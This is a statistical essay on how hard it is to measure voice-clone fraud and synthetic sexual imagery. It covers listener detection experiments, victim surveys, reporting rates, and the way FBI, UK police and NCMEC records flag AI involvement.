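Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 Americans and cloned their voices with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using two short recordings per person. They played single clips to 300 people, who judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran a similar test with 50 British listeners, using 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 people. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding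 Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who chose to play an online listening game. Their fakes came from 138 speech systems, some old, and not all were clones of particular people.

| Experiment | Listeners | AI voices taken for real | Real voices taken for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 38% |
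| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 28% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 29% | 36% |

Guessing would produce a 50% error rate in each column. In the first Lavan test, listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Müller and Choong's main finding is that players recognised 72.7% of real voices in a 2021 version of the game but only 64.1% in the new one, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed. They conclude that people have come to distrust genuine speech. The experiments by Lavan and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Their listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. People's judgement of a voice seems to depend partly on the other voices they hear. Because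 the newer game contained more convincing fakes, some of the drop may come from the mix of clips rather than a change in how people listen in daily life.

Voice-clone fraud also depends on whether the voice sounds like the right person. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to another 304 people without telling them that some voices might be AI-generated. About 80% of the time, listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same speaker to be one person. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 celebrities and found that they matched clones to the real speaker much less often, judging them to be different people in 41% of responses. But listeners also judged two real recordings of the same speaker to be different people 31% of the time, so cloning raised the rate by only ten percentage points.

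Only a few of these experiments resemble a scam. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax and lottery wins, and its 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But it used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the below-chance result may reflect those particular voices. Neither AI voice imitated a real person. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to a family emergency call. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person received a simulated scam call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's phone number. The participants found the calls highly persuasive. Fourteen people are too few to estimate an error rate, but the study suggests that knowing a voice well is not much protection when the number on the screen is also right.

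Practice doesn't seem to help quickly either. The listeners in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* got no better at telling AI voices from real ones after brief training, although their brain responses changed. Müller and Choong's players improved from 67% to 71%, but unlike fraud victims, they learned the right answer after every clip.

### How far to trust a victim's answer

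These error rates make a simple survey question about AI almost useless. Suppose 1,000 people had received a scam call in what sounded like a relative's voice, and interviewers asked each of them whether the voice was AI-generated. If the victims made mistakes at the same rates as the listeners in the experiments, the share answering "yes" would be as follows.

| True share of calls with a cloned voice | "Yes" at Barrington and colleagues' error rates | "Yes" at Lavan and colleagues' error rates (first test) |
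|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 38% |
| 10% | 35% | 38% |
| 50% | 47% | 40% |
| 100% | 61% | 42% |

In the last column, victims' answers barely depend on whether the caller used a cloned voice. A survey result of 40% "yes" would be consistent with no callers using cloned voices or with all of them doing so. At Barrington and colleagues' rates, the answers carry some information, but when 10% of calls use a clone, only about 17% of the "yes" answers are correct.

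Unlike listeners in a laboratory, victims usually know by the time they are interviewed that the call was a fraud. Del Mastro, for example, knows that the voice on the line was not her daughter's. This is good evidence of imitation but weaker evidence of AI, because a sobbing stranger can pass for a daughter, as the 45,440 American victims of family impostors in 2017 show. When Barrington and colleagues played clips of two real people with similar voices, the typical listener took them for the same person in 11% of trials, even without panic or a bad phone line. Victims who have since read news about voice cloning may attribute their mistake to AI, which is also less embarrassing than having been fooled by an actor.

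Victims who fail to recognize that AI was used are mostly victims of frauds with no familiar voice. If a caller claims to be from the bank, the victim has no known voice to compare it with and no reason to wonder later whether it was synthetic. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners took about 40% of generic AI voices for human even when they were listening for fakes. A victim's answer that the caller was a real person is therefore weak evidence when the caller was a stranger. A report that the caller sounded exactly like a particular relative, who turned out to be somewhere else, deserves more weight than a yes or no answer about whether AI was used.

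### Surveys that ask about voice cloning directly

Companies have surveyed the public about voice cloning. In McAfee's 2023 online survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries, one in ten said they had experienced an AI voice scam, and another 15% said it had happened to somebody they knew. News reports often add the two figures and say that a quarter of adults have "experienced" such a scam, which wrongly counts people who only know a victim. In 2024 the British bank Starling published a survey of about 3,000 adults in which 28% said that fraudsters had targeted them with a cloned voice in the past year.

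McAfee sells protection against scams, and Starling was launching a campaign to persuade families to agree on a secret phrase, so neither company had much reason to look for errors that exaggerated the problem. Their numbers could still be accurate.

Starling's 28% also fits badly with other evidence. Among the roughly 49 million people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, it would mean nearly 14 million targets in a year, about 40 times the estimated 340,000 frauds that began with a phone call. Some of the difference is legitimate, because a person who hangs up at once may count as "targeted" but not as a fraud victim. But it is hard to see how that person could tell within a few seconds that the voice was cloned.

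The answers to McAfee's two questions are hard to reconcile. If one adult in ten had been a target and the scams struck at random, a person with ten close friends and relatives would have a 65% chance that at least one of them had been a target (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Only 15% said they knew of one. Many of the "yes" answers may describe ordinary scam calls. That seems a likelier explanation than victims keeping quiet, because 77% of fraud victims in the American survey had told family or friends.

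To find people to interview, Cantor and colleagues put the official fraud questions to about 11,000 members of an online panel that anyone can join. On the question about paying for a supposed prize or grant, 22.5% said "yes", compared with 0.17% in the 2017 national survey. When the researchers talked to respondents, they found that people had been reporting spam and telemarketing. Some had probably not read the instructions, which an interviewer would have read aloud.

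Fake respondents may add to the problem. Dutwin (2026), in *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research*, warns that fraudulent answers in open panels are increasing. He has an interest in saying so, because he runs a competing panel that selects its members at random. Still, the 22.5% suggests that he is right to worry, whatever mix of causes produced it.

### Misdated frauds and very large losses

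Even careful surveys are subject to recall error, which better sampling would not remove. Some respondents remember a fraud as more recent than it was, so they may report one from 14 months ago as falling within the last 12, which researchers call forward telescoping. Others forget small frauds altogether.

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 respondents suffered a fraud in the past year and another 80 in the year before. If respondents misdate 15% of the older frauds as recent and forget 10% of the recent ones, the survey finds 72 + 12 = 84 victims, 5% too many. If the crime had doubled between the two years, there would be only 40 older frauds, and the survey would find 72 + 6 = 78 victims, slightly too few. The same memory errors can therefore make the estimate too high for an old type of fraud and too low for a new one. The best remedy is to interview people twice and discard from the second interview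 any fraud they reported in the first, though this costs far more than a single interview.

The other error affects estimates of money lost. Florêncio and Herley, then at Microsoft Research, explained it in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). A few victims lose most of the money, so even a representative sample of the population can give a very inaccurate estimate of losses. Nothing cancels out exaggerated answers, because nobody can report a negative loss. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one person claiming a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

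An invented example shows how much one answer can change such totals. A survey of 2,000 people represents 50 million adults, so each respondent stands for 25,000. Twenty respondents report a voice-clone fraud. Nineteen report losing £200 each and one reports losing £50,000. The total is £53,800 in the sample and £1.35 billion nationally, and the £50,000 answer accounts for 93% of it. If that person had typed one zero too many and lost £5,000, the national figure would be £220 million. Without that person, it would be £95 million.

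Dropping the largest answer does not fix a survey's estimate of total fraud losses, because some large losses are real. Of the frauds in England and Wales that involved a loss in the year to March 2025, 70% cost the victim less than £250 and 1% cost £10,000 or more. That 1% represents about 30,000 frauds and at least £300 million in losses, while the 2.1 million frauds under £250 cost less than £525 million in total. A small survey will usually include none of the victims with the biggest losses and underestimate the total, but occasionally it will include one and greatly overestimate it. Analysts can instead report the median loss and the share of victims in each loss band, as the Office for National Statistics does, and check the largest answers against bank records before publishing any total.

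### What a better question would ask

Since victims cannot reliably identify AI, interviewers should ask about things that victims can observe and leave the classification to analysts. For a suspected voice clone, the questions might run as follows:

- In the last 12 months, has anyone contacted you while pretending to be a person you know? Was it by phone, voice message or video?
- Did you hear a voice that you took for that person's? For how long, and did it answer your questions?
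- What did the caller know, such as names, nicknames or where the person was? Did the call appear to come from that person's number?
- How did you find out that it was not them? Did the police, your bank or anybody else tell you how it was done?
- Did you send money, roughly how much, and how much did you get back?

The interviewer would only then ask whether the victim thinks AI was involved, accept "don't know" as an answer, and follow up by asking why. For several of the surveys they tested, Cantor and colleagues also recommend collecting a short summary of the latest incident, which would let analysts remove spam calls.

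Analysts could then sort the cases by the strength of the evidence that AI was used. The strongest cases would be those where an investigator found the cloning account or the audio file. The second group would be cases like Del Mastro's, where the victim heard a specific relative's voice and later confirmed that the relative had not called. Long conversations in which the caller answered personal questions would be harder to classify, because the caller could be a skilled human impostor or someone using software that converts his speech as he talks. Calls from supposed officials would go into a separate group where the role of AI is unknown.

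Even with perfect questions, a survey would need a very large sample. In 2017, about one American adult in 5,300 lost money to somebody posing as a relative. At that rate, a survey would have to interview about 53,000 people to find ten victims, and if one respondent in a thousand wrongly answered "yes", it would also record about 53 false cases. Asking about attempts as well as losses would find more cases. Adding the questions to the Crime Survey for several years and pooling the answers would too.

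## Studies of who reports, and to whom

Victimization surveys can also record whom victims told. In the ten-country survey of image-based sexual abuse, Umbach and colleagues found that 38.8% of victims had reported it to the police, an online safety agency, or a website or search engine. Another 14.3% had told somebody, such as a friend, but made no report, while 30.9% had told no one and 15.9% preferred not to answer.

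Victims of fraud in England and Wales report one offence in eight, by the official estimate. The figure for image abuse is about three times as high, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that victims of image abuse are three times as likely to report.

### What the 38.8% includes

Umbach and colleagues state that 61.2% of victims did not formally report, but this counts everyone who declined to answer as a non-reporter. Only 45.2% said they had made no report. The reporting rate is therefore between 38.8%, if none of those who declined had reported, and 54.7%, if all of them had. Excluding them gives 46%. The true rate is probably nearer the lower end, because people who won't say in an anonymous survey how they responded seem unlikely to have gone to the police, but this is a guess. The share who told no one is similarly uncertain, ranging from 30.9% to 46.8%.

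The 38.8% also combines police reports with requests to websites, so it is only an upper limit on police reporting, which Umbach and colleagues describe as low. Victims' motives give a rough idea of the split. Of those who reported, 36.3% wanted the imagery taken down, 32.5% wanted the offender punished and 27.3% wanted the offender to face the legal system. Respondents could choose several motives, so between 32.5% and 59.8% of those who reported wanted punishment or legal action, which is 13% to 23% of all victims. Some of these may have asked only a platform to act, and other victims may have gone to the police for a different reason, such as identifying the offender.

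About 12.3% of respondents said that someone had posted, sent or shown an image of them, while 22.6% had suffered any of the five kinds of abuse. At least 46% of victims therefore knew of no posted image they could ask a platform to remove. A platform reporting rate should leave these victims out, which would raise it.

Other features of the survey probably make its reporting rate higher than the share of offences that are reported. About six in ten victims had suffered more than one kind of abuse, but the survey asked only what they had done about the most significant experience, and people are presumably less likely to report the others. The survey also misses victims who never find out. If 30% of the people depicted in synthetic images knew about them (the same invented figure as before) and 38.8% of those reported it, under 12% of all the people depicted would have made a report. Umbach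 and colleagues give no separate reporting rate for synthetic images.

The answers also cover decades, and some respondents said they had done nothing because less help was available at the time. The survey took place in 2023, before the American removal rules and the English offence of creating a fake, both of which could have raised reporting since.

### Checking the "one in eight" figure

ONS estimates that one in eight fraud offences in the year to March 2025 were reported to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service. Earlier figures are slightly higher. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites one in seven for the year to September 2024. ONS found 15% in the year to March 2019, and Professional Security, a trade magazine, reported 17% for the year to March 2017.

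Part of the decline may come from a shift toward smaller losses. In 2019, 58% of frauds with a loss cost the victim less than £250. By 2025 the share was 70%, even though prices had risen. If people seldom report small losses, the overall reporting rate can fall without victims becoming less willing to report a given fraud.

Comparing reports with survey estimates gives a reporting rate lower than one in eight. According to the Office for National Statistics, Report Fraud, which the City of London Police launched in December 2025 to replace Action Fraud, received 348,944 fraud reports directly in the year to June 2026. That is about 8% of the 4.5 million frauds that the Crime Survey estimates for the same year. The difference in years does not explain the gap, because in the year to March 2025 Action Fraud recorded 299,046 offences, or 7% of an estimated 4.2 million. One in eight would have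 been 525,000.

The two rates differ mainly because they come from different questions. The one-in-eight figure comes from victims' answers, and ONS describes it as the proportion of crimes that "come to the attention of the police or Action Fraud". A victim who rings the local police station counts, even if nobody passes the case on to the national service. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that police forces and other bodies should pass cases on but don't always. Some victims may also remember a call to their bank's fraud team as a report to the authorities, or cover several frauds in one report.

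Businesses affect the comparison in the opposite direction. They can report to the national service, but the Crime Survey does not include them. Removing their reports would lower the 8% and widen the gap, but only somewhat, because most reports come from individuals.

For computer misuse (hacking and viruses), the mismatch is reversed. The survey suggests that victims reported about 1 in 25 incidents in the year to March 2025, or roughly 28,000 of an estimated 692,000. Action Fraud recorded 55,576, about twice as many. Businesses may account for much of the excess, because ONS believes that crimes such as extortion by hackers are more likely to target companies. The survey rate is also unstable, since it was 1 in 15 six months earlier. Dividing recorded offences by survey incidents can therefore understate the reporting rate for one crime and overstate it for another.

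Including the reports that companies send would make the reporting rate for fraud look much higher. Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, referred 405,990 offences and about a million information reports in the year to June 2026. With the direct reports, the total is 1.75 million, or 39% of the survey estimate. But these referrals are little evidence of what victims do, because they count what banks and other firms passed on. UK Finance's referrals rose by 79% in a year mainly because its members became more involved.

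### Which fraud victims complain in the United States

American surveys distinguish more clearly between the places where victims complain. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses surveys that the Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, the victim had complained to someone other than family and friends, and that share hardly changed over the twelve years.

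Most of these complaints went to a company. About 30% of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Just over 2% complained to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Fewer than 3% complained to any government body, and 1.5% complained to the local police or a local consumer agency.

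Whether victims complained, and to whom, varied widely with the type of fraud. Among people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who bought fraudulent computer repairs. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but under 1% of those who bought fraudulent weight-loss products did. People who buy a useless diet pill may just think it did not work for them.

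These figures are a poor guide to voice-clone fraud. It has no seller, so victims cannot use the most common route for complaints. A parent who has paid a supposed kidnapper also has a more obvious reason to call the police than someone who bought a fraudulent diet pill. The rate of reporting to the police may therefore be much higher than 1.5%, but we cannot tell from Anderson's data how much higher.

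Complaint rates also differ between groups. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, analysed millions of complaints and found higher rates per person in communities that were more educated, richer, older, more urban and more heavily Black, and lower rates in heavily Hispanic communities. Anderson also found that more educated victims were more likely to complain, but he found no significant relationship with age. The age findings are compatible because Raval's rates depend both on how many residents were victims and on how many victims complained.

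There were several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims in the four law enforcement cases where Raval could compare them directly. Areas with more victims produced more complaints, so complaint data still indicate where a fraud is concentrated. They are much less useful for showing which victims do not complain, since earlier research found that Black and Hispanic Americans were victims at much higher rates than the general population.

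### Why victims don't report

In the 2019 Crime Survey, the most common reason for not reporting a fraud to the police or Action Fraud was that the victim had told a bank or other financial authority instead. This is sensible for many frauds, because the bank can cancel the card and return the money, while the police often have little information to act on. Only 18% of victims could say anything about the offender, and in bank and credit account frauds the figure was 9%.

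Shame matters too, but it probably explains only a minority of unreported frauds. Victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. In 40%, they said the fraud had not affected them, apart from any emotional impact. Hacking victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in only 5% of incidents, yet people report computer misuse less often than fraud. Shame may deter reporting more in voice-clone cases, where the victim has mistaken a stranger for their own child.

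Embarrassment seems to play a larger part with intimate images. Umbach and colleagues name embarrassment and helplessness as reasons victims stay silent. A Danish woman did not want the offender or, worse, other people to see the image. A Mexican man kept quiet so as not to seem weak. Almost half of the offenders were current or former partners, and the most common response was to confront the offender.

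Other victims thought they had no case. A Dutch woman wrote, "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't do anything." She may be right if the law covers only sharing, in which case her decision not to report reflects a coverage gap. If the law also covers taking or making the image, she is mistaken, and a public information campaign might have changed her decision. A survey that records only "did not report" cannot distinguish these cases.

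Victims also have reason to doubt that reporting works. For every action the survey listed, more of the people who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful. Earlier studies that Umbach and colleagues reviewed asked different questions but also found that many victims stayed silent. In one, 73% of victims had not sought help from anyone, and in another, of young Italians, 43.9% had told nobody.

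The effort of writing a report is another obstacle. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (Falduti and Radu, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers struggled to put simulated image abuse into words when they tried to report it. Falduti and Radu built a chatbot that asks short questions and drafts a report for both the platform and the police. Three legal experts rated the chatbot well, but no victims have tested it, so it is unclear whether it would lead to more reports.

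Falduti and Radu also say that cybercrimes are among the least reported crimes, citing a 2019 study by van de Weijer, Leukfeldt and Bernasco that compared identity theft, consumer fraud and hacking.

### Why one rate cannot stand in for another

The rates in the table differ because a victim can expect different things from each body. A bank may refund the money, a platform may remove the image, and the police may find the offender. Reporting to some bodies also takes more effort than reporting to others.

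| Harm | Reported to | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based sexual abuse, ten countries, since age 18 | Police, safety agency, website or search engine | 38.8% of victims |
| Fraud, England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Police or Action Fraud | About 12.5% of incidents |
| Computer misuse, England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Police or Action Fraud | About 4% of incidents |
| Consumer fraud, United States, 2005–2017 | Anyone except family and friends | About 45% of victims |
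| Consumer fraud, United States, 2005–2017 | Payment provider | About 12% of victims |
| Consumer fraud, United States, 2005–2017 | Any government body | Under 3% of victims |

Even the two British rates, from the same survey and for the same bodies, differ by a factor of three. Anyone who applied the fraud rate to synthetic images would be assuming that a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude of her is as likely to report it as a man who finds unexplained payments on his card. Researchers divide the number of reports by such rates to estimate hidden totals, so a rate three times too high would make the estimate a third of what it should be.

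Until surveys measure these rates directly, the best substitute is the rate at which victims report a similar harm to the same body, counted in the same unit. For voice-clone fraud, that would be the police reporting rate for scams in which someone posed as a relative and the victim sent money. For synthetic images, it would be the reporting rate for real images shared without consent, with a separate allowance for victims who don't know about the images.

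### When victims don't want a prosecution

A refund or a removal can be an effective response, so a victim who never calls the police is not always a failure of enforcement. About 900,000 of the frauds with a loss in the year to March 2025 ended without a full refund. If all of the roughly 525,000 frauds that victims reported to the authorities were among these, victims reported 58% of the frauds without a full refund. If reports were spread evenly over all frauds, they reported only one in eight. The reporting rate for unrefunded frauds alone would be a much better measure of enforcement than the overall rate.

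More of the victims who reported images wanted them removed than wanted someone punished, and a takedown request is the quickest way to do that. Others wanted no action. One Australian man described what had happened as army friends "having a laugh".

But a remedy for one victim does not deal with the offender. After a bank refunds a customer, the fraudster may still have the money and can ring somebody else, and after a platform removes a fake, its maker can post it on another site. The Minnesota man had made images of about 80 women, and a remedy for one of them would not have helped the rest. Police can also use reports to connect cases that look minor on their own.

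Victims' stated preferences may also depend on what they think is possible. Someone who expects the police to do nothing may say she only wants removal. Surveys should therefore ask what the victim wanted, whether she asked for it, whether she got it, and whether she would have gone to the police if she had expected them to act. A "yes" to the last question would mark an offence that weak enforcement had kept out of the records.

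## Complaint and police counts

A few agencies now count the crime reports in which victims mention AI. They use an AI flag, a mark on a complaint or crime record showing that AI was involved. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes public complaints about online crime, published its first such count for 2025. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 22,364 of the centre's 1,008,597 complaints that year were AI-related, with reported losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion for all complaints.

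The City of London Police, who run Report Fraud, announced in September 2026 that victims had identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the financial year 2025–26, up from 193 the year before. Losses in such reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

AI-related complaints were about 2.2% of the American total. The British share was about 0.3% of Report Fraud's 348,944 direct fraud reports in the year to June 2026, which overlaps the financial year by nine months. An eightfold difference between two rich countries with similar frauds is suspicious, and the way each agency counts may explain much of it.

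### How a flag gets onto a record

A crime is counted as AI-related only if someone notices or suspects AI and someone marks the record. At the FBI centre, the victim describes the crime on a web form. Analysts then review complaints "as appropriate" and add labels such as the crime type and an adjusted loss. There are also three extra labels, which the FBI calls descriptors: "AI Related", cryptocurrency and crimes against children. If the victim does not mention AI, the complaint will normally go unflagged.

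Police recording rules can also require officers to flag certain offences. According to a Home Office answer republished on Parallel Parliament, the counting rules required officers to add an "online" flag to any offence committed wholly or partly through a computer or network, and inspectors checked whether they did. Software now helps to apply flags more consistently. The Office for National Statistics lists four flags that the software covers, for knives, domestic abuse, child sexual abuse and online crime, but none for AI.

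When crime records have no flag for AI involvement, finding the cases later is expensive. Police Scotland's *Incident/ Crime Stats* (2025) records a request for crime figures based on words such as "deepfake" and "AI-generated". Police Scotland refused because it cannot search the text of its crime reports, and having staff read each report that might be relevant would have cost more than the £600 legal limit for such requests.

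### Why the American share is eight times the British

The FBI adds its label when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This is a looser rule than the British one, which counts only reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor. A complaint about a fake "AI trading robot" refers to AI even if no AI was involved, and so does one in which the victim mentions asking a chatbot whether the offer was genuine. If 1% of complainants mentioned AI for reasons like these, they would account for about 10,000 labelled complaints, nearly half the American count.

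At the American rate, Report Fraud would have had about 7,700 AI-related reports instead of 956. If criminals used AI equally often in both countries and victims were equally good at noticing it, the FBI's looser rule would have to explain the whole difference. About seven in eight of the FBI's flagged complaints would then have to be ones in which the victim mentions AI without identifying it as a factor in the crime, which seems high. The FBI could check this by having analysts apply the British rule to a random sample of 500 flagged complaints. If one in eight passed, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

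The American share remains well above the British share when the totals are adjusted. The FBI's total includes 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (fake emails, texts and calls), only 803 of them flagged for AI, and leaving these out raises the American share to 2.6%. The FBI's counts of flagged complaints by crime type add up to 13,496, which leaves 8,868 with no type. This seems to conflict with the FBI's rule that analysts can add the AI flag only after choosing a crime type. But complaints without a type are common across the whole database, and excluding them from both the flagged complaints and the total still gives a share of 1.8%, more than six times the British figure.

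The remaining difference could come from the forms, what victims have read about AI, or a real difference in crime. Age may also matter, since about 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over are flagged as involving AI, compared with 2.7% of those from people aged 17 or younger. Criminals may use AI more often against young people, or young people may be quicker to suspect it.

The two counts agree more closely on the kind of fraud. Investment fraud was the largest group in the British reports, often with AI-generated videos of celebrities seeming to endorse a scheme. In the American data, it accounts for 4,356 flagged complaints and $632 million, or 71% of the flagged losses. Even this agreement may partly reflect what victims notice, since a famous face in an advertisement is easier to check afterwards than a voice on the phone.

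The FBI also reports that losses in all investment complaints exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

Neither count isolates the harms that matter here. The FBI says victims of "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, claimed losses of more than $5 million in 2025, but it does not say how many of these scams used a synthetic voice. Synthetic sexual imagery has no crime type of its own. Some cases are probably among the 1,764 flagged complaints of extortion and the 763 of harassment or stalking, along with many complaints that have nothing to do with images.

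### How far the British rise is a rise in fraud

The British police count rose by 395% in a year. Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) presents a very similar figure as a rise in scams. That figure probably comes from the police count. If so, the headline is wrong, because the count measures reports rather than scams and covers every type of fraud, not only investment scams.

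A general increase in fraud reporting explains little of the rise in AI-related reports, because direct reports of all fraud increased by only 15% in the year to June 2026. Greater awareness of deepfakes, more use of AI by criminals and changes in the reporting system are more likely explanations. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud two-thirds of the way through the second financial year, and the Office for National Statistics warns that year-on-year changes in recorded fraud may reflect the new system. The City of London Police say in *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* that a 31% increase in reports of investment fraud is not solely due to more fraud.

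The first year also had only 193 reports, so a few hundred victims who learned the word "deepfake" from the news could produce most of the increase. Analysts could read a random sample of unflagged reports from both years to see whether they find the same growth without relying on victims to name AI.

### Reports follow attention

South Korean police began a crackdown on sexual deepfakes on 28 August 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* gives 367 reports in the first 29 days, or 12.66 a day, compared with 1.85 a day before the crackdown. The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* gives weekly figures and a total of 964 reports from January to 25 October. The two articles' figures can be used to estimate the number of reports in the crackdown's second month.

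| Period in 2024 | Reports per day |
|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 1.85 |
| 28 August to 25 September | 12.66 |
| Within it, 7–13 September | 17.57 |
| 26 September to 25 October (estimated) | about 5 |
| Within it, 18–25 October | 2.86 |

Offenders are very unlikely to have made seven times as many deepfakes in September as in the months before, just as police announced that they were looking for them. Most of the increase must have come from victims reporting offences that they would not otherwise have reported, some of them probably committed months earlier. If the number of offences did not change and victims had been reporting 5% of them, the reporting rate would have risen to 34% in the first month and fallen to about 8% by late October.

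The fall is harder to interpret. Victims with older cases may already have come forward, or the publicity may have faded. Offenders may also have been frightened off, since police had arrested several hundred suspects by then. Police could separate these explanations by publishing the date of each offence as well as the date of the report. If the September reports were mostly about images made earlier in the year, the spike reflected a backlog. If reports of new images also fell in October, deterrence would be more plausible.

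South Korea's broader law on sexual deepfakes took effect on 16 October, and reports in the following week were still far below the September level. One week is too short to judge a law, but the low count suggests that a new offence alone does not produce reports if public attention is moving elsewhere.

### Reports follow the law

In England and Wales, two offences introduced by the Online Safety Act quickly raised the count of recorded sexual offences. They are sharing or threatening to share intimate images, and cyberflashing, which means sending unwanted pictures of genitals. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2025), a campaign group summarising official data, reports that recorded sexual offences rose by 11% to 209,079 in the year to March 2025. The two new offences accounted for around 13,000 of the additional records, more than 60% of the increase. Without them, the rise would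 have been about 4%.

The coalition also notes that the survey data showed no significant change in the prevalence of sexual assault. The Crime Survey's questions that year did not cover image-sharing, so this finding does not contradict the 13,000 records, but there is also no survey trend to compare the new records with. The records do not separate synthetic images from real ones, since the offence covers both.

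The English offence of creating a synthetic intimate image, in force since February 2026, is likely to follow the same pattern. Any count in its first full year will look like a sudden rise in offending, but early growth in the count will depend heavily on how fast victims and officers learn that the offence exists.

Even a clarification of existing rules can change a trend in recorded crime. In April 2025 the Home Office reminded forces that a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery, not just shoplifting. Recorded robberies of business property then rose by 67%, so robbery overall rose by 10% even though robberies of individuals fell by 7%. An instruction to officers to flag AI use would probably also cause a large jump in recorded cases.

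### One company and a million reports

The most misleading AI count so far comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires technology companies to report child sexual exploitation material when they become aware of it. NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

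Most of the 2025 surge came from Amazon. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) states that Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports and that its reports contained no actionable information. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a republished Bloomberg investigation, traces them to scans of data that Amazon had collected to train its AI models. Software compared the files with a database of known abuse images of real children. According to Amazon, none of its reports were of AI-generated material. It had set the scanner to err on the side of reporting, which produced a high percentage of false matches.

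A report enters the AI count when a company ticks the single box labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The technical instructions say the box marks files believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies also tick it for other reasons, such as a user's text request for abusive images or, in Amazon's case, old images in training data. Amazon accounted for 380,000 of the 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. The New York Times used the 485,000 figure in an article whose headline described a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. About six months passed before Bloomberg's reporters established what the number meant.

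Later figures suggest that Pfefferkorn goes too far in concluding that there never was a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports, excluding Amazon's bulk submissions, of offenders possessing, making or trying to make such material. That is nearly three times the total AI count for 2024. However, about 145,000 of these reports concerned people who used AI tools to alter existing abuse files, and only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made material. In another 133,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell how AI had been used. The increase outside Amazon's submissions is therefore large, but its size depends on which of these categories one counts.

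The count could also fall for administrative reasons. NCMEC says Amazon's reports had already improved by early 2026. If the company also stops ticking the box for training data, the AI total could drop by a million in a year even if offenders' behavior did not change.

Pfefferkorn wants the form to let companies state exactly what role AI played. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the form, but that any form's usefulness depends on the information companies choose to enter. Both points apply to fraud and adult imagery. A useful flag would have separate fields for what the AI produced (a voice, a face, a nude image or just text), who says so (the victim, a company or an investigator) and what the evidence is. It would also allow "unknown", so that analysts could tell crimes that didn't involve AI from those where nobody had checked.

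### What official counts measure

In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel distinguished people's behaviour from the work organisations do to define, classify and record it. They argued that crime rates are a product of that work, so sociologists who used official rates to explain why some groups broke the law more often were explaining the wrong thing. In their view, the rates could properly be used to study how police and courts decide what to treat as crime, which was a worthwhile subject in itself.

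This goes further than the old complaint that official figures are incomplete, because it implies that a change in the figure may come entirely from the organisation. Amazon's reports fit almost perfectly, because they measured a scanner's settings and how much data it processed. The South Korean spike fits too, although the victims' decisions mattered as much as the police's.

Defenders of police statistics reply that the argument applies much better to some crimes than to others. Walter Gove, Michael Hughes and Michael Geerken argued in 1985 that American police figures were valid for serious crimes such as murder and robbery, because victims and police largely agree on what is serious enough to report and record. The usefulness of any figure depends on whether the organisation's part in producing it varies more than the offending does. For homicide, the organisation's part varies little,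 since few killings go unnoticed and forces have little discretion over whether to record one.

The Office for National Statistics takes a similar middle position. It describes police figures as "better indicators of police activity than crime trends", and the statistics regulator withdrew their official accreditation in 2014 because the underlying data might not be reliable. Yet the office prefers police data to its own survey for homicide, weapons offences and robbery. For robbery, this is because the survey sample includes so few victims that the estimate fluctuates from year to year.

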